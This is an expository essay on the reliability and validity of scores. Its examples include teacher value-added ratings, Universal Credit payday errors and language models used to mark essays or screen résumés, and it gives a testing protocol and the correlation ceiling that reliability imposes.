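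Averaging over several years makes teachers' scores steadier. If each year's changes and errors are unrelated to those of other years, the formula for Cronbach's alpha, with years in place of items, gives the share of variance in the averages that is due to lasting differences between teachers. When single years correlate at 0.30, this share is 0.46 for two years and 0.56 for three. It would take 21 years of scores to reach 0.90, Nunnally's minimum for decisions about individuals. For three-year averages, McCaffrey and colleagues estimate a share of about 0.55 for elementary teachers and 0.66 for middle school teachers.

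They also calculated what this would mean for a district that gave tenure only to the top 60 percent of its teachers. If the district knew every teacher's lasting effect exactly, the average effectiveness of its teachers would rise by 0.04 standard deviations of student test scores. Using one year's scores would lose about 47 percent of that gain in elementary schools, and using two years' scores would lose about a third. Averaging recovers a good part of the benefit, but the benefit is very small. Averaging also counts an old, bad year against a teacher who has since improved, and it doesn't remove errors that recur every year.

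### Lederman v. King

Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher in Great Neck, New York, challenged her score in court. The state's growth model, a type of value-added model, gave her 14 out of 20 points for 2012–13, a rating of Effective, and 1 point the next year, a rating of Ineffective. In the first year, 68.75 percent of her students met the state standards in both English and mathematics. In the second, 61.1 percent met the standard in English and 72.2 percent in mathematics, about twice the state average.

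The state replied that she was confusing achievement with growth. According to its expert, 26 of 32 students had done worse than similar students elsewhere. The objection was fair because a class can match last year's pass rate and still have made less progress from where it started.

Justice Roger McDonough of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, accepted the distinction but ruled for Lederman in the 2016 case *In the Matter of the Application of Sheri G. Lederman*. He held that the state had not explained how her score could fall so far when her students' results were statistically similar. This "wholly unexplained swing" from 14 to 1 was one of five grounds for the ruling. Three others concerned her small class, the difficulty strong students have in showing growth, and evidence of bias against teachers of very strong or very weak students. The fifth, which McDonough found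 the most telling, was that the state fixed in advance the percentage of teachers in each category.

According to an expert witness, 7 percent of teachers were rated Ineffective every year, however well students did across the state. A quota like this is another reason a teacher's rating can change even if their teaching hasn't. A teacher whose students make the same progress two years running can still drop a category if other teachers' students make more.

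McDonough set aside only Lederman's score and rating for 2013–14. He found them arbitrary and capricious, which in law means that they lacked a sound basis in reason or disregarded the facts. He declined to rule on the growth model itself, considering that part of the case moot because the state had already suspended the model's use in employment decisions through 2018–19 and planned to replace it. He did not decide how much of the drop was measurement error, and another teacher with an erratic score could not cite the decision as a finding that value-added models are unreliable.

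According to a footnote, Lederman was rated Effective again in 2014–15, with a score much closer to 14 than to 1. A lasting decline in her teaching is therefore unlikely to explain the low score. It could still have come from sampling error, an unusual class or one bad year, and three yearly scores are not enough to tell which.

### The same salary in different months

A monthly salary, unlike Lederman's effectiveness, leaves an independent record. Universal Credit, a British benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, falls as a claimant's earnings rise. The Department for Work and Pensions calculates it over monthly assessment periods, which start on the day of the month when the person first claimed. A computer adds up the wages that employers report as paid during each period. When payday falls on a weekend or public holiday, employers usually pay early, so a salary can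 count towards the previous period.

Danielle Johnson claimed Universal Credit on 31 August 2017. Her assessment periods therefore ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next, and her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) sets out the 2018 calendar for a claimant in a similar position. Five assessment periods contained one salary, three contained two, and four contained none. Johnson's benefit was about £750 in a period with one salary, about £480 with two, and over £900 with none. Claire Woods, another claimant in the case, had a sister whose periods began on the 15th and who did not have this problem.

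Human Rights Watch's *Automated Hardship* (2020) describes a single mother in London, "Janet R.", whose employer paid her a regular monthly wage. Her first three benefit payments were £388, £2,020 and £1,406. According to the report, the payroll data showed how much an employer had paid and when, but not which period of work the money was for. Janet had appealed after the first payment, but the second was most likely high because the system recorded no wages.

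Over a year, the errors in measured income nearly cancel out, but the errors in the benefit do not. Claimants with children could earn a certain amount each month, called the work allowance, before their benefit fell by 63 pence for every further pound. In 2020 the allowance was £292 for those who also received help with housing costs. For a claimant with a monthly salary of £1,000, the total deductions over two months are

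one salary in each period: 2 × 0.63 × (1,000 − 292) = £892

both salaries in one period: 0.63 × (2,000 − 292) = £1,076

The claimant loses £184 each time this happens, because the allowance goes unused in a period without earnings. At the lower 2018 allowance of £192, four such periods would cost a claimant about £484, close to the £500 a year that Johnson said she lost.

The government argued in court that payments were meant to fluctuate, because the benefit was intended to respond quickly to changes in people's lives. Lady Justice Rose rejected this argument for these claimants. She found that their work and family circumstances had not changed, and that the payments varied only because payday fell close to the end of the assessment period. The variation was therefore error in the procedure.

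The government did win on one point. The Court of Appeal rejected a lower court's interpretation that the existing regulations already allowed an adjustment. But it held that refusing to add an exception for such a common and predictable problem was irrational. Lord Justice Underhill stressed that the decision did not affect the lawfulness of Universal Credit more generally.

*The Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) came into force in November 2020. They let officials move a monthly salary to a different assessment period, so that each period ordinarily contains no more than one from the same employer. The Department for Work and Pensions says in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) that the problem affected less than 1 percent of working claimants. That could still be many people, as the Court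 of Appeal had mentioned a possible figure of 85,000.

The change did not help everyone. LITRG, a British group that gives tax guidance to people on low incomes, warns that people paid every four weeks will still occasionally have two payments in one period. They receive 13 wages a year, so in 11 periods out of 12 the system records a single wage, which is about 8 percent less than their true monthly average. Figures for consecutive months would usually match exactly, even though both were too low. According to the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), some claimants' recorded earnings in those 11 periods fall just short of the amount that would exempt them from a cap on benefits.

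### Checks that separate error from change

Jacobs and Wallach suggest that the developers of Universal Credit could have anticipated the problem by checking whether measured income depended on when the assessment period began. One year of payroll records would have been enough to recalculate each person's monthly income for every possible starting day. Because the records are fixed, any difference in the results must come from the procedure. The check has to cover the whole month, since a developer who tested only periods starting on the 15th would have found nothing wrong with monthly salaries.

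The Florida researchers similarly scored the same teachers with two mathematics tests their students had taken. In Palm Beach elementary schools, the year-to-year correlation in teachers' scores was 0.30 with the first test and 0.48 with the second. In Duval, it was 0.30 with the first and 0.16 with the second. Real changes in teachers' general ability cannot easily explain these gaps, because the teachers and years were the same. But one test had consequences for schools and the other did not, so teachers may have changed how they prepared students for one of them.

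Scoring the same data repeatedly cannot show how much chance affected the data itself. A tester can estimate this by taking two measurements a short time apart. For example, a school could give students two versions of a test two weeks apart and calculate a teacher's value-added score from each. Teaching would hardly have changed, so most of the difference between the scores would be error. However, students might remember questions from the first version, and the comparison would not detect any effect of having a difficult class, because it would influence both scores.

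A tester can estimate reliability without a second test by randomly dividing each teacher's students from one year into two halves, scoring the halves separately and correlating the results across teachers. Both halves have the same teacher and year, so their scores differ mainly because of sampling error. If the halves correlate at r, the reliability of the score for the full group is 2r/(1 + r).

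In Dade's elementary schools, the variance shares in the table imply a correlation of about 0.55 between halves and a reliability of 0.71 for full groups. The expected correlation between years was only 0.30. The gap between these last two figures is the yearly change, which may come from either the class or the teacher. Many middle school teachers have several classes a year. If a teacher's classes get similar scores in the same year but the scores differ between years, the cause is unlikely to be a single disruptive student and more likely to be a change in the teacher, the school or the test.

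Some changes build up gradually, for example as a teacher adjusts to a new curriculum. A model with a changing true score allows for this by assuming that each year's true score depends partly on the last one. Let R be the reliability of a single year's score and ρ the correlation between true scores one year apart. If the errors are unrelated and R and ρ stay constant, then

correlation one year apart = R·ρ

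correlation two years apart = R·ρ²

Scores from two years give only the first equation, which has two unknowns. A third year supplies the second equation. The table shows that a correlation of 0.50 between consecutive years can have three quite different explanations.

| One year apart | Two years apart | R | ρ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | All error, no change |
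| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.80 | Some of each |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | All change, no error |

McCaffrey and colleagues tried models with gradual drift and found evidence of it for some districts and scoring models. But models without drift generally fitted at least as well, so the team assumed that each year's change was unrelated to the next year's. Under that assumption, the correlation between two scores is the same however many years separate them. A single bad year lowers R just as random error does, so a tester also needs split samples to tell the two apart.

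These checks describe groups of teachers. For one teacher, an official can compare the change in score with the standard errors of the two scores. If Clifford's scores were percentile ranks, the jump from 6 to 96 was about 3.3 standard deviations. With Dade's middle school figures, sampling error alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.83 standard deviations between two years. Clifford's jump would be about four times that size, which sampling error alone would be very unlikely to produce. In the noisiest of the Florida middle school results, the typical difference would be about 1.16, and the jump would be less than three times as large. Among thousands of teachers, a few differences of that size would occur by chance every year. Judging whether chance could explain Clifford's jump would require the standard errors from the New York model.

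## Testing a language model used as the measuring instrument

A language model may score the same résumé or essay differently each time it runs, while a value-added model always returns the same score for the same student records. An employer or school that scores with a language model therefore has three extra sources of variation to deal with. First, the model chooses its words partly at random. Second, its scores can depend on how someone words the instructions or lays out the text. Third, most customers use a model that runs on another company's computers, and that company can update or withdraw it.

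Randomness is the easiest of these to suppress. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and a lower temperature favours the most likely words. Suppose a model that marks essays out of 10 gives a probability of 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "6". At a temperature of 1, it picks each score with those probabilities, so two runs agree 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent, of the time. At 0.3, the probabilities become about 0.79 and 0.21, and agreement rises to 67 percent. At 0, the model always picks the most likely word, so every run gives a 7.

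Suppose a language model gives an essay a 7 with probability 0.55 and a 6 with probability 0.45. At a temperature of 0 it gives a 7 every time, so rerunning it doesn't show that the two marks were almost equally likely. Rerunning the same instructions also doesn't show how much the mark depends on their wording. If rewording them lowers the probability of a 7 to 0.45, the average mark at a temperature of 1 falls by a tenth of a point, but the mark at a temperature of 0 falls by a whole point. A rerun on the same afternoon would probably use the same version of the model too. A tester who reports perfect agreement at a temperature of 0 has therefore removed the variation from random sampling and held the wording and the model version constant. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026), a study of questionnaires that language models answer about themselves, notes that such a setting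 would make repeat reliability 1.0 "by fiat".

### The same candidates in five presentations

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tests how often hiring decisions change when only a résumé's presentation changes. The researchers invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, using job requirements from O*NET, an American database of occupations. Each occupation had two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates, who differed in skills, experience and achievements. The researchers settled these facts before producing any résumés.

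They then produced five résumés for each candidate. The original used bullet points. One variant padded the same facts with redundant summaries, another turned the bullet points into paragraphs, and another had the smoother prose of an AI rewrite. The last imitated the damage text-extraction software can do, including lines in the wrong order. An automatic check rejected any résumé that lost a required fact, gained a relevant skill or revealed the candidate's level. Of the 510 résumés, 505 passed.

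Each model scored one résumé at a time against the requirements of the job. Chen and Xiao compared the scores afterwards, so the order in which a model saw two candidates could not affect the result:

decision = sign(score of A − score of B)

They measure validity using pairs in which one candidate was stronger by design, as the share in which that candidate got the higher score. Their flip rate is the share of decisions that changed when both candidates switched from the original résumé to the same variant.

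| System | Validity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.781 | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.644 | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.611 | 31.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.576 | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.551 | 28.5% |
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 0.488 | 4.0% |
| TF-IDF (keyword matching) | 0.476 | 5.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B picked the stronger candidate most often, but nearly three in ten of its decisions changed with the presentation. The keyword programs' decisions rarely changed, but they put the stronger candidate first less than half the time. Chen and Xiao warn against recommending the keyword programs for this consistency, because the variants deliberately kept many of the phrases the programs count.

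The format of the request explains part of the models' poor performance, but not the flips. Developers train chat models with particular markers around each user message, and the table's results for both Llama models and Gemma were obtained with those markers. Without the markers, Llama-3.1-8B's validity fell to 0.622 and its flip rate rose to 35.7 percent. For Gemma, adding the markers doubled validity from 0.287 to 0.576 but also raised the flip rate from 36.3 to 45.6 percent.

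Flips include ties that become preferences as well as reversals, and a flip can correct a wrong decision. A fifth of the pairs consisted of two candidates at the same level, where it matters less who comes first. Even if all of those decisions flipped, at least 11 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's decisions between unequal candidates must have flipped too.

Chen and Xiao do not report how often decisions changed when a model scored the same résumé again, so sampling noise may account for some of the flips. Applicants would be affected either way, but an employer could reduce sampling noise by averaging several runs, while averaging would not help if the model responds badly to a layout. But the test was lenient in always giving both candidates the same kind of résumé, because a preference for polished prose would raise both scores and largely cancel out. It would not cancel out among real applicants,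 only some of whom have polished their prose.

Extraction damage changed 47.2 percent of Qwen's decisions, AI polish 40.4 percent, paragraphs 38.0 percent and padding 25.2 percent. Chen and Xiao offer these figures only as an illustration, since Qwen was not clearly better than keyword matching. Polish is the most debatable of the four changes, because good prose is evidence of competence for some jobs. Decisions that change because of extraction damage are the hardest to excuse, since the employer's software causes the damage.

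### Evidence from larger models

All six language models in that test have eight billion parameters or fewer and are much weaker than leading commercial models. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those three date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models.

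The researchers collected 186 job descriptions and used language models to write résumés that met exactly the stated requirements. They then removed one to three required qualifications, or added one to three preferred ones, to create pairs in which one candidate was known to be better. The model under test received both résumés in random order and could choose one or abstain.

When the candidates differed by one qualification, the three large models chose the better candidate in 82 to 93 percent of pairs. With three differences, they did so in 98 or 99 percent. Llama-3.1-8B chose the better candidate in 64 to 67 percent of pairs with one difference and 73 to 81 percent with three. At least 90 percent of the large models' errors were abstentions, whereas Llama-3.1-8B picked the weaker candidate in 65 percent of its errors. Results were similar across three wordings of the instructions.

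In a test closer to the question of presentation, Castleman and colleagues copied a résumé, reworded it without changing the qualifications, and gave the two versions different signs of race and gender, such as names or awards. A model should abstain from choosing between the two. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained in 99 percent of pairs, GPT-5 in 98 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 95 percent, compared with 18 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. For nurse practitioners, GPT-5 abstained in 84 percent. When the researchers removed the option to abstain, the models tended to select White men least often, although GPT-5 showed negligible differences between groups.

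The large models' high abstention rates suggest that rewording affects them much less than it affects small ones. But this was an easier test than Chen and Xiao's. A model that compares two résumés directly can judge the candidates equal, whereas one that scores them separately might give one 71 and the other 73, which would put one ahead in an employer's ranked list. Castleman and colleagues also used no damaged layouts. The models' validity scores fell on real résumés from a Reddit forum, from 0.94 to 0.87 for GPT-5 and from 0.97 to 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.

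We therefore can't assume that a current commercial model changes 30 or 40 percent of its decisions when the presentation changes, or infer a low flip rate from high validity. An employer can measure the flip rate by running Chen and Xiao's test on the model it intends to use.

### What reruns have found

Many more researchers have rerun a model on unchanged text, and the results vary widely. Agreement is highest when the model works through a detailed marking scheme. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, used gemini-3.8-flash to mark a mathematics entrance examination for Belgian engineering students. For each answer, the model decided which of several criteria the student had met, and ordinary code added up the points. The ICC for a single run was 0.99, and two runs differed on average by 0.58 points out of 40.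 In *Explain Your Code* (2026), a model regraded transcripts of 50 oral programming examinations five times, with an ICC of 0.978.

Agreement between repeated ratings was much lower in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026). GPT-4o-mini rated 11,513 academic papers three times each from their abstracts, and the ICC was 0.417 even at a low temperature of 0.3. Averaging up to five runs for about 230 of the papers made the ratings more consistent but did not move them to the right part of the scale. As a result, with a fixed cut-off of 6, agreement with the papers' true accept-or-reject status stayed at a kappa of about 0.05.

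A model can have a high ICC and still often change its score between runs. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) had three models each mark 996 short answers three times. Their ICCs ranged from 0.935 to 0.977, yet two runs gave exactly the same score only 36 to 72 percent of the time. The differences were small, averaging at most 0.24 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The fine-tuned models in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) had ICCs of 0.79 to 0.87 and repeated their marks exactly in 36 to 50 percent of cases. Such small differences hardly matter in feedback to a student, but they can decide whether someone near the pass mark passes.

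Repeated runs agreed even more closely in *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), where a model inferred people's ratings of an experience from what they had written about it. Of 11,020 texts, 80.9 percent got the same score in all three runs, and the runs correlated at 0.992. The predictions agreed with people's actual ratings 67 percent of the time.

A model's reliability also depends on the quality it has to judge. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, studied systems that infer a caller's emotions or engagement and adapt to them. They divided 15 Polish call-centre conversations into 552 segments and had three models assess each segment four times at a temperature of 0.3, using both the recording and a transcript. The table gives average ICCs for some groups of measures.

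| Group of measures | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affect alignment | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Cognitive style | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Engagement | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Personalization | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Only 31 of the 213 measures reached an ICC of 0.90 in all three models. Measures that count words or length were generally stable, while those that require interpretation varied more. The newer Gemini model was more stable than the older one in most groups of measures but less stable in personalization, so a tester can't assume that an upgrade preserves reliability.

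Averaged over four runs, 89 measures reached 0.90 in all three models. Averaging helps a company that analyses calls after they end, but a system that changes its tone during a call has to act on a single run. Measures of emotion, which such a system would probably rely on most, were among the least stable.

### Whether a rerun is a retest

Krzemińska and colleagues call their results test-retest reliability, though they also compare reruns to the two halves of a split test. Milano and Marocco (2026) reject the term in *Beyond Persona Prompting*. They trained language models to answer personality questionnaires as 500 simulated people with fixed traits, and gave each questionnaire twice with different random seeds. The scores correlated at 0.63 to 0.69 on average, similar to results when real people retake short questionnaires. But real people's moods and circumstances change between sessions,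 whereas here only the random choice of answers differed, so Milano and Marocco call the result "generative stability".

The older name is defensible. A stored text cannot change between runs as a person can, and Jacobs and Wallach's definition covers reruns because identical inputs are also similar inputs.

A buyer who reads that an oral examination has a test-retest reliability of 0.978 will expect a student to get about the same mark next week. *Explain Your Code* warns that the figure concerns only the grading of a fixed transcript. A second examination would involve new questions and answers, and the reliability of a single 16-minute sitting remains unknown. Milano and Marocco's caution is justified, and "agreement between reruns" would be a clearer name for the statistic when a model does the scoring.

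A delayed rerun is a real retest only if something can change in the meantime. If an employer has downloaded a model and keeps its files and software fixed, a month's delay should make no difference. With a hosted model, a delayed rerun also tests whether the provider has changed anything. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* repeated its questionnaire items after about eight months. The answers correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.53 for items repeated within one session, so time and changes by the providers added almost nothing to the sampling noise.

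### Changing the version or the model

Deliberate upgrades have much larger effects. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 2,377 essays from Brazilian and American collections, at least three times each with few exceptions. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company, the newer one was harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000. A school that upgraded between two year groups could mistake such a shift for a decline in its students' writing.

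All 12 models had similar correlations with the human marks for the Brazilian essays, between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlations would not have revealed that the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average. Rewording the marking instructions could also change which models were harsh. Kendall's tau between the models' harshness rankings under two wordings was 0.89 in Portuguese, but only 0.56 in English.

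These were upgrades between models with different names, so they don't show that providers often change a model silently. A customer can avoid such upgrades by requesting an exact version, but only until the provider withdraws that version, as happened to one model during the study. Sunkavalli checked for silent changes by having every model mark the same 12 essays at three points during the work, at a temperature of 0. The problem this check found was that the withdrawn model refused every request, which would have been obvious anyway. Regular checks are still worthwhile because some model names can point to different versions over time, but there is little evidence that silent changes have distorted scores.

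Averaging repeated runs does not correct a model's severity. In Sunkavalli's study, one or two runs were enough to reach a dependability of 0.80, and much of the variation between runs came from the temperature setting of 0.7. Yet the averaged marks were less accurate than a second trained human marker on three of the four sets of American essays. *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026) found little benefit in combining runs that were already stable.

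Sunkavalli had more success with recalibration, which means comparing a model's marks with human marks on a small sample and correcting for the difference. Recalibration reduced the false 133-point decline to about a tenth of a point. In the worst case, it cut the share of essays that wrongly fell below a pass mark from 56 to 10 percent. However, it could not remove disagreements about particular essays.

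*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared how reliably people and language models score writing. Thirty American college students each wrote two stories and two emails in Chinese. Two trained people and seven models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the generalizability coefficient, a measure of reliability, was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for models. With one rater and one task, it was 0.57 for people and 0.39 for models on stories, and 0.54 for people and 0.29 for models on emails.

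The models' main weakness was that they disagreed about which texts were good. The variance component for this disagreement was 0.31 for stories and 0.40 for emails, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 for the human raters. It also includes sampling noise, which Song and colleagues could not separate out because their design had no reruns. A panel of one person and two models was more reliable than three models. For emails, though, adding a second model to a panel of one person and one model made the panel less reliable, because the models then made up two-thirds of the average.

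The comparison somewhat favours the human raters because it treats an early chatbot and much better later models as interchangeable. It also includes only two human raters and 30 students. It is stronger evidence about the danger of swapping one model for another than about how a good current model compares with a trained examiner.

### The case against language models as judges

Chehbouni and colleagues object more generally to using language models to judge other models' output. They argue that researchers adopted the practice on four weakly supported assumptions: that the models can stand in for human judgement, are capable evaluators, make evaluation easy to scale up, and save money.

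Chehbouni and colleagues base their argument about reliability on studies in which irrelevant features changed the verdict of a language model used as a judge. Judges have favoured an answer because of its position in a list, its length or a recognisable name attached to it. Some are also easy to manipulate. In work the paper cites, small changes led models used as safety filters to pass up to 100 percent of harmful responses as harmless. The paper discusses these findings as failures of test-retest reliability, but repeating the tests with identical inputs would not have revealed any of them.

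Chehbouni and colleagues also question the usual defence of language model judges, which is that they agree with people. Developers often test a judge against SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings. They compared how three groups of researchers had asked models to rate fluency. One group gave no definition of fluency, another wrote its own, and the rating scales ranged from 1–3 to 1–100. Agreement is hard to interpret when the people and the models had different instructions. Judges may also favour text from related models, which matters when developers use the same family of models to produce training data and to evaluate the result.

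The best reply is to compare the models with the people they would replace, on a task with clear criteria. On 1,752 examination scripts, the marks from Schaus and Ronval's system correlated with instructors' marks at 0.92 to 0.97 and differed from them by an average of 4.7 to 7.1 percent of the scale. Schaus and Ronval cite research showing that human examiners' severity drifts as they tire, that they give an average script a higher mark after several weak ones, and that they give lower marks for content when the handwriting is untidy. Their system scores each answer separately, so neither the previous student's work nor the answer's position in a list can affect the mark.

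This reply works for mathematics with a detailed marking scheme. Schaus and Ronval had rewritten the instructors' criteria and adjusted them on four or five scripts per question, and none of their five research questions concerned the effect of rewording those criteria. Their result also provides little evidence about judging a research paper or a caller's emotions, because nobody can reduce those judgements to a list of steps. Chehbouni and colleagues published in August 2025, so the failure rates they cite probably do not describe current models. Their more lasting point is that a developer has to test each use separately, and success in marking trigonometry does not remove that need.

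### A short protocol

The following plan suits an organisation that wants to score people's written work with a language model. Steps 2 to 4 require 1,700 scores for 100 texts.

1. Choose at least 100 texts from the kind of people the system will score, including plenty near the cut-off. If 10 percent of 100 decisions flip, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points; with 400 decisions it is about 3.
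2. Score each unchanged text five times at the temperature planned for actual use. Turn off caching, as Krzemińska and colleagues did, so that the software cannot return a stored answer.
3. Make four altered versions of each text, such as a different file format, a different layout, a longer version and a polished one. Check that the facts survive and score each version once. Compare the flip rate with that of the reruns. Compare candidates across versions too, since real applicants will not all use the same one.
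4. Score the original texts with eight other wordings of the instructions. This is within the range of six to ten that Kishore recommends.
5. If the organisation will use only one model, test that model and any planned replacement. A claim about capable models in general needs more than three, from different companies.
6. Keep a fixed set of texts with human marks, and rescore it on a schedule and before every upgrade. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of Sunkavalli's five version changes, but the smallest required about 100.
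7. Record the exact model version, the provider, the date, the temperature, the full instructions, the software that extracted the text and every raw output, including failures.
8. Report the ICC for a single run, the typical error in points and the flip rate at the real cut-off, separately for reruns, presentations, wordings and models. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents gave no measure of agreement between raters that corrected for chance.

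## What a reliability result says about validity

A protocol like this measures how steady the scores are. It provides much less evidence about whether the scores mean what the vendor claims or suit a particular use. The same personality score could be valid for starting a conversation with a career adviser but not for rejecting a job applicant.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Random error harms some of them more than others.

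| Aspect | What it concerns | Effect of random error |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Whether the scores look plausible | Some scores look absurd |
| Content validity | Whether the operationalization covers the relevant parts of the construct | None directly |
| Convergent validity | Whether the scores agree with accepted measures of the same construct | Agreement looks weaker than it is |
| Discriminant validity | Whether the scores also capture other constructs | Overlap looks smaller than it is |
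| Predictive validity | Whether the scores relate to other properties that the construct should influence | Relationships look weaker |
| Hypothesis validity | Whether the scores are useful for testing theories about the construct | True hypotheses are harder to confirm |
| Consequential validity | Whether the effects of using the scores are acceptable | Chance decides some cases |

Low reliability mostly leaves content validity intact, because an exam that covers the whole syllabus still covers it when the examiners mark erratically. Discriminant validity can even appear to improve. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of quality of life and perceived social support, whose measurements should be related only as far as the constructs themselves are. Suppose a quality-of-life questionnaire measures only social support. With no random error, its scores would correlate perfectly with those from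 a social support scale. If both instruments have a reliability of 0.50, the correlation will be only 0.50, and a researcher could easily conclude that they measure different things.

The same fault can be classed as a failure of reliability or of validity. In their 2019 draft, Jacobs and Wallach imagined measuring income by what people had received so far that month, and treated the influence of pay dates as a failure of discriminant validity. Universal Credit had nearly the same fault, and a reliability check would have found it.

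### The ceiling on correlations

Convergent and predictive validity depend heavily on correlations, and reliability limits how high those can go. Let x be a person's score, made up of a true score t and a random error e, and let y be anything else, such as later performance at work. If the error is unrelated to y, then

cov(x, y) = cov(t, y) + cov(e, y) = cov(t, y)

Dividing by the standard deviations of x and y gives

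corr(x, y) = corr(t, y) × √(var(t) / var(x)) = corr(t, y) × √reliability

No correlation can exceed 1, so corr(x, y) cannot exceed the square root of the reliability of x. A reliability of 0.50 therefore caps the correlation at about 0.71. The correlation reaches that cap only if y contains no measurement error and correlates perfectly with the true score. If y also has a reliability of 0.50, the cap falls to 0.50.

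This limit is generous, since scores with a reliability of only 0.25 could still correlate with something at 0.50, which would be useful for many purposes. A tester can also divide an observed correlation by the square root of the reliability to estimate what the correlation would be without random error in the scores. *Effect Sizes and the Disattenuation of Correlation and Regression Coefficients* (Osborne, 2003) gives an overview of such corrections. If a hiring score has a reliability of 0.80 and correlates with job performance at 0.30, removing its random error would raise the correlation only to 0.34, so the correlation must be weak mostly for other reasons.

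The ceiling assumes that the error is unrelated to y. Value-added scores for elementary teachers in Dade correlated at about 0.30 from year to year, which suggests a ceiling of 0.55. But a disruptive class could lower both a teacher's score and the class's results on a second test. The two measures from that year could then correlate above 0.55, because they share an influence that the year-to-year coefficient counts as error. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that no definition of a replication is correct for every purpose. Applying the ceiling requires a coefficient whose errors are unrelated to the outcome in question.

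### What "necessary but not sufficient" leaves open

Textbooks often say that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. *Validity in Psychological Tests* repeats this, and also reports a 2017 review by Flake and colleagues which found that researchers often offer reliability as their only evidence of construct validity. That evidence is not enough, because reliability sets a maximum for how strongly a score can correlate with other variables, but no minimum. A perfectly reliable score can therefore be unrelated to anything of interest.

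The ceiling does support the other half, at least for correlations. Scores with zero reliability correlate with nothing else, so nobody can use them to tell people apart. But validity also covers what the scores mean and whether they suit their use, so the ceiling limits only one kind of evidence for it. The ceiling would limit all of validity if, as the psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 in a line Bandalos recounts, "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates".

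The slogan that reliability is necessary for validity leaves open how much reliability is necessary and which coefficient should show it. Internal consistency isn't always needed. A researcher might measure hardship by counting events in the past year, such as a bereavement, a burglary and a layoff. If these events are unrelated, Cronbach's alpha will be about zero, but a second count from the same records would still give the same totals, and the totals might predict illness quite well.

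Harold Gulliksen found in 1945 that raising a test's reliability can lower its validity under certain conditions. *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* traces this result through later psychometrics. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* describes the extreme case, in which all the items are equally difficult and so consistent that everyone gets either a perfect score or zero.

A test can become more reliable and less valid at the same time. For example, a test might have 20 yes-or-no questions, each of which half the candidates answer correctly, and ability might be normally distributed. If each question correlates with ability at 0.40, the total score has a reliability of about 0.79 and correlates with ability at 0.89. If each question instead separates the top half from the bottom half without error, the reliability rises to 1 but the correlation with ability drops to 0.80, because the total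 no longer distinguishes people within each half. The correlation is still below the ceiling set by reliability, which has also risen to 1. *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, a reply to Jane Loevinger, accepts that this paradox exists but argues that people greatly exaggerate how often it arises in real aptitude and achievement tests.

In their 2019 draft, Jacobs and Wallach wrote that validity "only matters insofar as our measure is reliable". In the 2021 paper they say more mildly that people may not want to trust the measurements of a model that lacks reliability. The later wording is better because reliability comes in degrees, and scores too noisy for judging one teacher can still give a good average for a thousand, provided the errors are random. One could fairly reply that the average is then the measure, and that it is reliable, but a reader who applied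 the draft's sentence to the individual scores would throw away useful data.

### Reliable scores that mislead

Some American hospitals use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to those with the greatest needs. Jacobs and Wallach discuss an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues of one such model, which used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Two equally ill patients can have very different costs if one of them has trouble getting to a doctor. The analysis found that Black and white patients with comparable future costs did not have comparable health. This is stronger evidence of a problem with the proxy than the finding that only 18 percent of the patients the model picked were Black, which means little without knowing how many of the neediest patients were Black.

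A rerun would not have exposed this. A fixed model returns the same score for the same billing records, and poor access to care often lasts for years, so even new records would repeat much of the error. Unequal access can actually raise the reliability coefficient. Suppose that costs vary because of need (a variance of 100), access (25) and chance events (25), and that these are unrelated to one another. Then

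reliability = (100 + 25) / 150 = 0.83

correlation between cost and need = √(100 / 150) = 0.82

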